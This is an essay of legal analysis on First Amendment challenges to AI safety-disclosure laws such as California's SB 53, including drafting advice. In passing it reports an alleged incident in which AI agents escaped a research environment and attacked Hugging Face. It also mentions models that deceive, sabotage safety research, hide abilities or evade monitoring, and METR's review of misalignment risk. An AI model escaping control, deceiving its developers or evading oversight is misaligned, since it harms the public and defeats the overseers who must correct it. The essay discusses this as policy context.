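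It is hard to predict which test a court would apply to the rest of the framework. A developer would argue that the document describes company policy, not a product, and that choosing a danger threshold requires the kind of prediction that made climate-risk reports noncommercial speech. California would respond that the framework determines how the company tests and releases the products it sells. A court might well accept California's argument for the procedural topics and reject it for the thresholds.

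### Whether the definition of catastrophic risk imposes the state's view

In *X Corp.*, California chose categories such as hate speech and misinformation, so a company that answered had to take a position on a political dispute. A developer could argue that SB 53 does the same with catastrophic risk. The legislature, not the developer, chose which dangers the law covers, and it left out bias, fraud by human users and lost jobs. In its findings, the legislature described a "concern" that advanced AI could cause catastrophes and wrote that the public needs to know about serious risks.

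The definition determines the subject of the developer's speech, which is enough to make the law content-based, but it leaves the conclusions to the developer. A company that thinks fears of losing control of AI are exaggerated can set a high threshold, report that its model fell well below it, and add that it considers the scenario implausible. Because the statute defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one, the developer could also conclude in its assessment that there is none.

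SB 53 also prescribes no wording, unlike the conflict-minerals rule and California's cancer warnings. A developer may define its terms and put its results in context.

Akerman compares SB 53's definition with the one in Colorado's 2024 AI law, which xAI challenged before the state repealed it. Colorado required developers to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" but exempted differential treatment intended to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. xAI called this definition "politicized," and it did treat similar practices differently depending on their purpose. SB 53's definition is based on deaths, serious injuries and property damage, which almost nobody defends.

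People disagree about how likely those harms are, especially from a model that evades control. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that in July hundreds of agents running on the company's experimental models left their research environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. California has not proved its allegations, and an attack on a website is much less serious than a mass killing. Still, an incident of this kind would help the state show, as *NIFLA* requires, that the harm is not purely hypothetical.

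A developer may have a better argument that the definition is vague than that it is political. Akerman lists "expert-level assistance," "materially contribute," "meaningful human oversight" and "evading the control" among the terms that the Illinois law leaves undefined, and California's law uses the same terms. The firm doubts that a separate vagueness claim would succeed, since courts tolerate more imprecision in civil regulation than in criminal law. But a developer has to interpret each unclear term before it can report a result, which makes the report look less purely factual.

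### Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments

The duty to summarize catastrophic-risk assessments is the publication duty most like those California failed to defend in *Sanchez* and *NetChoice v. Bonta*. The summaries must also cover the results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework. A challenger would argue that California is again making companies predict contested harms and publish the predictions.

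Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges seem more wary of disclosures that portray a company's product as harmful, or undercut the company's own message, than of those that explain how a product works. This pattern, which they caution is not a formal rule, would help the challenger. A risk summary could be either kind of disclosure, because the developer decides whether its results are alarming or reassuring.

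California's best reply is that the section requires the framework to cover how a developer assesses whether a model "has capabilities" that could pose a catastrophic risk, but does not require the developer to estimate the probability of a catastrophe or give the model an overall risk rating. A developer could therefore comply by stating which capabilities it tested, how the model performed and whether that performance crossed the company's threshold, all of which it could check against its own records.

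On that reading, most of the provision resembles the Scope 1 emissions figures that the *Sanchez* panel treated as commercial speech. The names and roles of outside evaluators are plainly factual. "Other steps taken" is vaguer, but it covers what the company has already done.

But "results" could also include the conclusions of the developer's experts about the danger. If the state required the developer to publish those conclusions, a court following *Sanchez* would probably treat them as noncommercial speech and apply strict scrutiny. California would then have to explain why confidential filing would not be enough. It could argue that outside researchers find mistakes that officials miss, but it would need evidence of this.

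The Illinois General Assembly text also requires developers to provide the summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims." This may help the state. Test scores fit such a format much better than arguments do, so the requirement supports reading the provision as a demand for data.

Developers may also say that candid summaries will be used against them in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026) describes a suit that four nonprofits filed on November 12 to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's company from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits rely partly on the companies' own acknowledgments that AI could destroy humanity. The article's examples are voluntary remarks by executives, such as the estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really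 badly," but future plaintiffs could use compelled risk summaries in the same way.

That is a real burden, and it gives a developer a reason to write as blandly as the law permits, but it probably doesn't make the disclosure unduly burdensome. Manufacturers face the same problem when they report product defects, and a developer can limit its exposure by reporting measurements and leaving out speculation.

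### How real statements would sort

A dispute over OpenAI's framework shows how closely facts and policies can be connected. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, had triggered the high-risk threshold but that OpenAI did not appear to have added those safeguards before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the model's safety report.

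The safeguard requirement is a policy, which OpenAI can describe without adopting anyone else's opinion. Whether the company had installed particular safeguards by the release date is a factual question. But whether the framework required them depends on what OpenAI's own sentence means, and a test or company record may not settle that.

Anthropic's 2026 risk report contains a clear example of a forecast. The company judged that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. In October, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and not because of the company's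 safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

| Statement | Made by | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Models with high cybersecurity risk must have special safeguards | OpenAI | Policy |
| GPT-5.3 Codex triggered the high-risk threshold | Midas Project | Fact about a rating, although the rating may rest on judgment |
| The safeguards were not in place at release | Midas Project | Fact, if the parties agree on which safeguards count |
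| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low in July 2026 | Anthropic | Forecast |
| The evidence was "far from adequate" to rule out misalignment with confidence | METR | Judgment about how much evidence is enough |

METR's review would help a challenger show that "low risk" is not a purely factual statement. Two expert groups examined much of the same evidence and reached the same conclusion, but they disagreed about how strongly the evidence supported it. A court that defines "uncontroversial" as the absence of a good-faith dispute over the evidence would have to give that disagreement weight.

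But Anthropic was reporting its own conclusion, so the disagreement counts more against a law that dictates a risk rating than against one that lets the developer choose and explain its own.

Both sides could also cite the review when arguing about required publication. California could say that a public report gave outsiders a definite claim to examine. But METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A developer could therefore argue that confidential access reveals more than publication and compels less public speech.

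### The ban on false and misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. These provisions restrict speech rather than compel it, so *Zauderer* does not apply.

The state can easily justify regulating misleading advertising, because under the first step of *Central Hudson* the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech. A company that advertises a model with made-up safety tests is engaging in ordinary deception. Regulating statements about compliance is nearly as easy to justify, since they mostly concern what the company did.

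A challenger would focus on everything else the ban covers. It applies to any statement on the subject, which could include an executive's newspaper column or testimony against a bill. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, and most of the justices rejected the idea that falsehood alone removes constitutional protection. A developer would also argue that officials should not decide which side of a scientific argument about AI is misleading.

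California could point to the exception for statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that sincerely but unreasonably played down a danger could still face a penalty of up to $1 million. A reasonableness standard is common in consumer protection, but it would be unusual for political debate. A newspaper that defames a public official, for example, is liable only if it knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

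This is less alarming because the ban covers only risk from the developer's own models, so general remarks about the future of AI probably fall outside it. A court could also borrow from securities law. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court said that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong, though it can mislead investors if the speaker omits important facts about how it formed the opinion. Under that approach, Anthropic would not be liable for calling its risk low just because METR found the evidence thin, but it might be if it had concealed test results suggesting the risk was higher.

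With those readings, the ban would probably survive a facial challenge under *Moody*, because its lawful applications to marketing and compliance outweigh the doubtful ones. A developer penalized for an op-ed would have a much better case. New York and Illinois use the same language.

States can already punish many false safety claims without this provision. On October 14, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices for marketing ChatGPT and related products as safe, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. California's November suit alleges that OpenAI endangered and misled the public (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). According to the complaint, the company had promised strict control and constant oversight of its experimental tests. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair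 competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

Both sides in a challenge to the disclosure laws could use these cases. Findings against OpenAI would give California some of the evidence of misleading safety claims it would need after *Sanchez*, although they would concern only one company. But a developer could cite the same lawsuits to argue that the state can deal with deception after the fact, without making anyone publish a framework. California would have to answer that such suits do nothing about a company that says too little for anyone to prove it lied.

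### The duty to follow one's own framework

A large developer that departs from its framework faces the same maximum penalty as one that fails to publish it. California would defend this as a rule about conduct. If a company has said it will run a particular test before release, the violation is skipping the test. The Supreme Court took a similar view of promises in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), when it allowed a source to recover damages from a newspaper that broke its promise to keep his name secret.

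The analogy has a weakness. The newspaper chose to make its promise, and the Court stressed that the law it had broken applied to everyone. SB 53 requires developers to make commitments and then enforces those commitments, and it applies to only a few AI companies. A developer could argue that the state is using compelled speech to create liability, and that the penalty discourages companies from making ambitious commitments.

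Developers have an incentive to commit to less in the documents they publish. A developer that writes "we will generally consider outside testing" takes on less legal risk than one that promises outside testing of every model. Similarly, platforms could avoid Florida's rule on explaining content removals by removing fewer posts. The comparison is imperfect, since removing posts is protected expression and testing a model is not, but the incentive still affects what a developer is willing to write.

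California can reply that the law doesn't lock developers into an old opinion, because they may revise their frameworks at any time if they publish and justify the changes. This flexibility makes the duty easier to defend but also less useful, since a company can weaken a commitment that it would otherwise break.

Ambiguity is a bigger problem in practice. If California had tried to penalize OpenAI over GPT-5.3 Codex, the case might have depended on whether the Midas Project or the company had read the framework correctly. A judge wary of First Amendment problems would probably accept the developer's interpretation, at least if it was reasonable and the developer had explained it before releasing the model. Otherwise, the state would be penalizing a company for unclear wording in a document it had required the company to write.

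A court would probably uphold the duty to follow a framework as a regulation of conduct when the duty concerns testing, security or staffing. The duty would need closer review if the broken commitment was a promise to publish something. Because the provisions are severable, a court could strike down the duty to publish a framework and leave developers with an enforceable duty to write and follow one privately.

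### Who might sue, and when

xAI is the obvious candidate among developers, having already sued over California's training-data law and Colorado's AI law. OpenAI and Anthropic would be awkward plaintiffs in Illinois after supporting that state's law. A trade association such as NetChoice could sue for members that prefer not to do so in their own names.

A developer could also wait for the state to act and raise the First Amendment as a defense. It would then be arguing about a particular document and penalty, which avoids the difficulties of a facial challenge. But the state might choose the court. California filed its suit against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, and state judges do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit on federal constitutional questions. *Sanchez* might therefore not bind the court in a penalty case under SB 53, while a developer that sued first in federal court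 would have the benefit of it.

The timing is good for an early challenge in New York, because the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and no one can yet accuse a developer of delay. But Second Circuit precedent makes New York a less attractive place to sue. In Illinois, Akerman expected courts to take little interest before the middle or end of 2027. Many companies may prefer to wait until the Ninth Circuit decides xAI's appeal and the Supreme Court decides whether to hear the Oregon drug-price case.

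The federal government could also become involved. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. It also gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to publish a list of onerous state laws, including any that may compel AI companies to disclose information "in a manner that would violate the First Amendment."

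The order criticizes a Colorado law but does not mention SB 53 or the RAISE Act. It tells federal officials to draft legislation that would override conflicting state laws. The exceptions it lists include child safety and data centers, but not catastrophic risk. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois acted despite the administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

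Attorney General Pam Bondi created the Task Force on January 9, 2026, in a memorandum to Justice Department employees titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*. She named interstate commerce, conflict with federal regulations, and any other reason a law might be unlawful as grounds for suing. Despite the order and the Task Force, state laws stay in force until a court blocks them or Congress overrides them, as BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains.

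The Task Force does not appear to have challenged any of the three safety-disclosure laws by early December 2026. The Justice Department did join xAI's suit against Colorado's 2024 law, which the state then repealed and replaced with a narrower one. Akerman doubts that the lawsuit was the only cause, because Colorado's governor had reservations about the law from the start and political support for it was already weakening. Illinois passed its law 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, so the same pressure would probably achieve less there.

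The federal government would have more difficulty than a developer in bringing a compelled-speech suit, because the right to stay silent belongs to the companies and the United States does not have to publish a safety framework. It could more easily sue in its own name over interstate commerce or a conflict with federal law. To make the First Amendment argument, it would probably have to support a developer or trade group that had already sued.

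The administration also has reasons to avoid a sweeping First Amendment theory. The same executive order directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would also be subject to the First Amendment. A rule that subjected nearly all corporate reports to strict scrutiny would apply to that standard and would endanger federal securities and product-safety filing requirements. The government may give an early indication of its position in the brief that the Supreme Court has requested in the Oregon drug-price case. The Solicitor General's office, which normally writes such briefs, also has a seat on the Task Force.

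## Drafting a disclosure law to withstand a challenge

Many of the weak points in SB 53 are single words, such as "results" and "justification," so a legislature could fix them and still require publication. Most of these fixes would leave the public with less information about risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that a poorly written law can also hurt other states, because it may produce a precedent that endangers better laws. Congress faces the same choices, since a bipartisan group of House members has introduced a bill that would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set disclosure rules for training data.

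### Asking for facts

The verb in a disclosure clause matters because a developer that must "assess" or "evaluate" a risk has to form an opinion, while one that must "list" its tests and "state" its scores can copy them from its records. In the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the central problem was a duty to "opine on" harm to children. California had told businesses to address eight kinds of harm only "to the extent applicable," but this did not help because, the panel reasoned, a business would still have to inquire into a risk before leaving it out. In *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, Goldman (2024) thought the ruling cast doubt on risk-assessment laws in general, including those for AI.

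A drafter can avoid much of the First Amendment difficulty by requiring only facts, such as each test's name, date and score and any threshold the developer had set. The public then loses the developer's view of what the score means, which may be the most useful part. A model can also score low on a test of dangerous capabilities because the testers gave it little time or few tools, and that score could falsely reassure people. The law should therefore also require the test conditions, which are facts too.

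### Tying the disclosure to a product and its users

Ninth Circuit panels have been more willing to treat a disclosure as commercial speech when it concerns a product for sale. A legislature could therefore move material out of the company-wide framework and into the report that accompanies each model. A developer would then state who tested that model before release, instead of describing its general approach to outside testing. The statute could also identify who would use the information, such as a hospital or a software company deciding which model to build on.

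A disclosure law built entirely around products would leave out models that are not on sale. Developers use some models internally before releasing them, and during that time a thief could steal the weights or the developer could lose control of the model. The public would learn nothing about those dangers from such a law.

### Avoiding the state's vocabulary

Sokhansanj and Arnold also advise legislators not to make businesses adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. SB 53 avoids this problem better than California's social media law did, but it still requires developers to publish assessments of "catastrophic risks." A drafter could use that term only in the definitions, to set the law's scope, and let developers refer simply to a chemical-weapons test in the documents they publish.

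The word "justification" carries more legal risk. Judge Michael Mosman, who first heard the Oregon drug-price case, refused to apply *Zauderer* because companies had to "justify" their side of a controversy, even though he did not think the required narratives were the kind of non-factual statement that normally rules out that test. The Ninth Circuit reversed him without deciding whether *Zauderer* applied, so another judge could still find his reasoning persuasive. A duty to describe a change and give its date would give a challenger much less to argue.

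Oregon's statute lets manufacturers add any information they consider relevant to the price increase, a provision worth copying. A similar sentence in an AI law would confirm that a developer can say it thinks the state exaggerates the danger.

Dropping the state's terms makes reports harder to compare. If each developer names and measures dangers in its own way, a reader cannot tell which model did worse.

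### Allowing redactions

Allowing redactions reduces the burden on developers and weakens any claim that the law takes their trade secrets. Oregon's experience shows that companies will use them freely. By May 2020, as Koh recorded in *Stolfi*, drug makers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports, or more than four per report. PhRMA put the total above 10,500 by December 2023. Oregon had not disclosed any of the information claimed as secret. Many of the claims may be valid, but a company has little reason to limit its claims if nobody examines them.

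As enacted, *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires developers to explain their redactions and keep the originals, but it does not assign any official to check the redactions. A legislature could let the attorney general inspect a sample. It could also specify a minimum that developers may not redact. A developer might be allowed to withhold the questions in a biological-weapons test, but not the fact that it ran the test. That would keep more information public, though a developer could object that even disclosing the existence of some tests reveals a weakness.

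### Building a record of need and cost

Oregon's legislature explained its purpose unusually well. It described the state as a major purchaser of drugs and said the reports would help public and private buyers negotiate discounts. The Ninth Circuit, as quoted by Philomath News, then called it "common sense" that collecting and publishing the information would advance the state's goal.

SB 53's findings are more general. They mention public trust, accountability and competition, but do not specify who will use each disclosure or for what purpose. They also call for "objective" reporting, which supports reading the law as a demand for facts.

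A better legislative record would include testimony from customers, insurers and researchers about decisions they could not make using what developers already publish. It would also include developers' estimates of the staff time needed to comply, and explain why voluntary publication or a state investigation would not be enough. Gathering this evidence takes time, and the field changes quickly. If legislators focus the record on customers, they may also leave out details that only safety researchers would use, such as how a developer tested whether a model could evade monitoring.

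### Making provisions severable

SB 53 has a severability clause, but a clause may not be enough. In the Oregon case, PhRMA's First Amendment argument addressed only the duty to state the factors behind a price increase, but Judge Mosman declared the whole reporting requirement unconstitutional because he thought the state had raised severability too late. State lawyers need to argue severability in their first response.

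California's children's code gave a business a chance to correct violations before the state sued, but only if the business had substantially complied with the duty to write risk reports. Because of this link, the trial judge concluded that California could not enforce the rest of the law as the legislature had intended without the reports, so she blocked the entire law. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit kept the report requirement blocked but let the rest of the law survive for the time being, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Portion of California AADC* (2024).

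SB 53 has a similar dependency. A transparency report must summarize assessments the developer conducted "pursuant to" its framework, so if a court struck down the entire framework duty, the summaries would have nothing to refer to. A drafter could avoid this by requiring a summary of any test the developer ran before release.

Severability also carries a safety risk. A court might leave in force only the duties to publish release dates and supported languages, and legislators might then assume that the law still worked. A fallback clause would help by requiring the developer to file an item confidentially with the state if a court blocked the requirement to publish it.

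### Why confidential filing still raises a speech question

The main Supreme Court case on confidential filing is *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021, available on FindLaw). California required charities to give its attorney general a federal tax schedule naming their major donors, generally those who had given more than $5,000 in a year. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations annually. The state promised to keep the names confidential, but two groups refused to hand them over because they feared reprisals against donors. The Court ruled for the two groups, 6–3.

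Chief Justice John Roberts applied "exacting scrutiny," which requires a disclosure requirement to have a substantial relation to a sufficiently important government interest and to be narrowly tailored to it, although it need not be the least restrictive means available. Only two other justices joined the part of his opinion that chose this test, according to SCOTUSblog. Justice Thomas would have applied strict scrutiny, and Justices Alito and Gorsuch saw no need to choose because the requirement failed both tests.

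Roberts found a "dramatic mismatch" between California's interest in policing fraud and its demand for every charity's donor list. The trial judge had found no concrete case in which collecting the lists in advance helped an investigation. The state could have used a subpoena or an audit letter, but its officials had not considered either. The attorney general's website had also accidentally displayed nearly 2,000 of the lists, and an expert witness could open hundreds of thousands of confidential files by changing one digit in a web address. Roberts did not rest the decision on these leaks, because disclosure to the government alone can deter people from joining a cause.

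Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the decision "marks reporting and disclosure requirements with a bull's-eye," because challengers would no longer have to prove that disclosure had harmed anyone. Her warning overstates the risk to laws requiring company reports, because the case protected freedom of association, and a safety report does not reveal who supports a political cause. The closest parallel in the AI laws is Illinois's annual ownership statement, in which a privately held developer must name everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more, but buying shares is not much like joining an advocacy group.

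In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit held that requiring businesses to write risk reports compels speech even if the reports stay confidential, citing *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, a case about charities' donor disclosures. California argued that the reports were incidental to its rules on data collection, but the panel replied that a state cannot shield a reporting requirement from a First Amendment challenge by bundling it with rules on conduct.

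Confidentiality can still affect which test applies. In *Stolfi*, Koh proposed reserving strict scrutiny for reports to the government that require political or ideological statements. That rule would give confidential filing a large advantage over publication. The panel did not adopt it, although the newsletter article *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, from Part of the Appeal, describes the decision as if it had.

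### Summaries of risk from internal use

The quarterly summaries that developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services are hard to defend as commercial speech, because some of the models they cover are not for sale. A summary that contains forecasts could therefore face strict scrutiny.

California would have a stronger argument on tailoring for SB 53 than it had for collecting charities' donor lists. It collects summaries from perhaps a dozen companies, whereas it demanded donor lists from 60,000 charities. Officials also cannot subpoena evidence of a danger inside a company if they have no reason to suspect the danger. SB 53 allows only staff who need the information to see it, and the legislature recorded that it required secrecy because publication could threaten public safety.

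But SB 53 requires the office to review only the incident reports, not the internal-use summaries, and a challenger would notice that gap. If nobody reads the summaries, they will look like the donor lists. The legislature should direct the office to read them, state a purpose for collecting them, such as emergency planning, and require the office to record when a summary leads to action.

The law could also require more factual content, such as which unreleased models a developer's staff used, what access those models had to company systems, and whether any model got around the company's oversight. The state would then lose the developer's estimate of the danger, which an emergency planner might want most. A compromise is to require a summary of any estimate the developer has already written, without requiring a new one. SB 53's phrase "any assessment" suggests this approach, although the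 law separately requires the framework to describe how the developer assesses risk from internal use.

The drawback of confidential filing is that customers and independent researchers see none of the information. The state could publish an anonymized summary in its own name, but there are so few developers that readers might easily guess which company each passage described.

### Critical safety incident notices

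Incident notices are the easiest confidential reports to defend. They describe events that have already happened, and a subpoena cannot replace them because the state cannot investigate an incident it doesn't know about. Employees might report some incidents, and all three states protect those who do, but without required notices the state would have to rely on someone coming forward.

One required item calls for judgment, because the developer must explain why an incident qualifies. If a model deceived its developer, that explanation requires concluding that the behavior showed "materially increased catastrophic risk." A company could object that the state is forcing it to admit a danger it disputes.

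A law could require developers to report whenever a model disables or evades monitoring outside a test, and state that a report is not an admission of risk. The state would receive more reports, including trivial ones. But unlike most legally safer wording, this would also provide more information about safety.

### Independent audits

Cooley (2026) says Illinois's audit requirement reflects a shift from making companies document their safety procedures to making them show that the procedures work. The Illinois General Assembly's text involves three documents, which raise different speech questions.

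| Document | Who speaks | Who publishes | What the developer must say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit report | The auditor | Nobody; the developer keeps it | Nothing |
| Redacted audit report | The auditor | The developer, within 30 days | It must post the auditor's findings and describe its redactions |
| High-level summary of the findings | Probably the developer, though the law names no author | The developer, within 30 days | It must give an account of the findings, including criticism |

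Hiring an auditor and giving it access to company records are mostly conduct rather than speech. The auditor speaks voluntarily, since it can decline the job. The First Amendment problem arises when the developer must post the audit results, which could include criticism and recommendations the developer thinks are wrong.

The scope of the audit makes the Illinois law harder to defend. The auditor checks compliance with all of Section 10, which includes the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Read literally, the law may require an auditor to decide whether the company misled the public and the company to post that conclusion. Illinois could avoid this by limiting the audit to testing, security and the other steps in the framework.

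A larger change would be to have the auditor file its report with the state, which would publish a redacted version. The developer would then not have to publish anything itself. Officials would also see the full report, whereas the current law gives them only a redacted copy. But the state would have to protect valuable secrets, and California's poor handling of the donor lists shows that a state can fail at this. Customers might also be less likely to find the report on a government website.

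Auditors do not yet have settled standards for this work. Akerman notes that no broadly recognized certification exists. It also notes that the Computer and Communications Industry Association urged Illinois to study the question first, as Virginia and Connecticut had chosen to. Until there are standards, two competent auditors could disagree about whether a developer had "substantially complied."

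The law could list the checks an auditor must perform and require the auditor to report the outcome of each, rather than give an overall opinion. Accountants already offer this kind of service, called an agreed-upon-procedures engagement. The public would learn whether the developer ran the tests it promised, but not whether the auditor thought those tests were good.

### One risk-assessment clause in two forms

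SB 53's present clause requires summaries of a developer's risk assessments and their results. A legislature could easily write something more vulnerable:

> Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer shall publish an assessment of the catastrophic risks the model poses to society and explain why any remaining risk is acceptable and why its safeguards are adequate.

A stronger version would read:

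> When a large developer releases a frontier model to customers, it shall publish a list of the tests it ran to measure whether the model could help make a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or escape human control. For each test, the developer shall state (1) the date, and the tools and safeguards in use; (2) the score; (3) any threshold the developer had set, and whether the model reached it; (4) the name of any outside evaluator; and (5) any safeguard the developer added because of the result. If the developer ran no test on one of these subjects, it shall say so. The developer may add any explanation and need not predict the likelihood of harm.

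| Weaker wording | Replacement | Legal gain | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an assessment" | Tests, conditions and scores | Records can confirm the answers | The developer's overall estimate of risk |
| "poses to society" | "releases to customers" | Links the disclosure to a product | Anything about models used only internally |
| "catastrophic risks" | Three named subjects | The developer need not adopt the state's label | Dangers outside the three subjects |
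| "why any remaining risk is acceptable" | Whether the model reached the developer's own threshold | Replaces a value judgment with a company policy | The reasons for accepting the risk |
| "justify the adequacy of its safeguards" | Safeguards added | No duty to defend a decision | The developer's view of whether they work |
| No right to add context | Any explanation allowed | The developer can dispute the state's concern | None |

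The sentence about missing tests is the riskiest part of the stronger version. A statement that a company ran no weapons test sounds like an accusation, much as the conflict-minerals statement did. But without that sentence, a developer could avoid disclosure by not testing, and readers might not notice. The sentence stands alone, so a court could strike it and leave the rest in place. The clause does not require developers to run any test, because such a requirement would be a conduct rule.

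### Whether bare facts would tell the public enough

Critics could fairly say that the stronger clause protects the law by leaving out what people most need to know. Few readers can tell what a score on a virology test implies about the risk of a biological attack. Developers choose their own tests, and a model with several reassuring scores may still pose a danger that none of the tests measured. Experts judge risk by weighing many such results together, and the clause doesn't require anyone to publish that judgment.

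The main reply is that other people can supply the judgment once they have the facts, many of which only the developer can provide. The Knight Institute describes developers as gatekeepers of information about how their systems are built and operate. A researcher who knows the score, the test conditions and the threshold can explain to customers and journalists what they mean, and can point out a poor test. A false score is also much easier to prove than a dishonest forecast, so the ban on misleading statements would be easier to enforce.

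If developers redact the test conditions, outsiders will have little to interpret. Developers may also stop volunteering their own forecasts if they fear penalties for getting them wrong. SB 53 already exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a legislature could go further by protecting any sincere forecast published with its main assumptions. Congress gave public companies a comparable protection against private lawsuits over their forecasts in 1995.

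## Whether rules on conduct would face less constitutional risk

Most ways of making a disclosure law less vulnerable to constitutional challenge leave the public with less information, so a legislature might prefer to tell developers what to do instead of what to publish. The Ninth Circuit panel that blocked California's climate-risk reporting requirement said the state could regulate emissions directly. A conduct rule, which requires or forbids an action, usually faces lighter First Amendment review than a duty to speak.

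AI developers can make the unusual argument that a rule about how they build or release a model is really a rule about speech, because their products consist of code and many of them produce text. xAI has already made this argument against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems.

### Why conduct rules usually face lighter review

The First Amendment does not protect illegal acts merely because people use words to carry them out. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), a union of ice peddlers in Kansas City picketed a wholesaler to make it stop selling to nonunion peddlers, an agreement that Missouri law prohibited. The Supreme Court upheld an order against the picketing, even assuming that the pickets' message was true, because the picketing's purpose was to bring about a crime. Similarly, a thief who sold stolen model weights would not escape punishment because he negotiated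 the sale in writing.

Some conduct communicates a message. In 1966, David O'Brien burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War, and the government prosecuted him. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction and set out a test for laws that regulate conduct but incidentally burden expression. The law must be within the government's power and further an important interest. That interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression, and the burden on expression must be no greater than necessary. The government won because it used the cards to run the draft, which gave it a reason to protect them regardless of O'Brien's message.

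Courts do not apply even that test when the conduct expresses nothing. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials tried to close an adult bookstore for a year because customers were having sex and soliciting prostitution there. The closure would also have stopped the store from selling books, but the Supreme Court saw no First Amendment problem because the illegal activity had nothing to do with the books. The Court said it would look more closely at a law that inevitably singles out people engaged in expression.

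An AI developer would rely on that exception because a law modeled on SB 53 would cover only a few companies, nearly all of which make systems that generate text. The state would answer, more persuasively, that a company's computing power and revenue determine whether the law applies, and that a rule against theft or sabotage does not depend on what a model writes.

*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) helps states most, because the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required some speech. Congress had denied federal money to universities whose law schools did not give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The schools objected to the military's exclusion of openly gay people, and argued that hosting recruiters and sending emails for them was compelled speech. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the law governed what schools had to do, and that a notice giving a recruiter's room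 and time was incidental to that duty. He compared the law to a ban on racial discrimination in hiring, which requires an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only."

A state that required developers to test their models could probably require a short record showing that each test took place. But it could not use *FAIR* to defend a requirement to publish a long risk assessment. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument in *NetChoice v. Bonta*.

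### The limits set by *Sorrell* and *Chiles*

In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down, 6–3, a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records showing which drugs each doctor prescribed. Vermont argued that it was regulating access to a commodity, but the Court reasoned that creating and sharing information is speech. A developer could cite that reasoning against limits on collecting training data or distributing weights. However, the Court objected mainly that the law stopped drug companies from using the records for marketing while letting researchers and others use them. It suggested that a broader privacy law with few exceptions would have been easier to defend.

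*Chiles v. Salazar*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on March 31, 2026, is a more serious obstacle. Colorado had barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the law as it applied to her conversations with clients. The lower courts called those conversations professional conduct and applied rational-basis review, the most lenient constitutional test.

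The Court reversed, 8–1. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a state cannot turn speech into conduct by calling it a treatment. He accepted that the law might regulate conduct in other cases, such as those involving electric shocks, but Chiles only talked. The law also discriminated by viewpoint, because it let her support a client's gender transition but not help a client who wanted to avoid one.

Gorsuch then limited the argument that a law affects speech only incidentally. A state can use it in two situations:

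- The law restricts speech only because the speech is closely tied to separate illegal conduct, such as an offer to sell contraband.
- The law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message, as when a ban on outdoor fires stops someone from burning a flag.

A rule requiring developers to secure model weights is easy to defend, because its purpose is to stop theft. A rule requiring models to refuse certain questions is much harder to defend, because it restricts text based on what it says. The state would have to show that the text is closely tied to a crime. Step-by-step help for someone who has announced a plan to make nerve gas probably meets that standard, but a general chemistry lesson probably does not.

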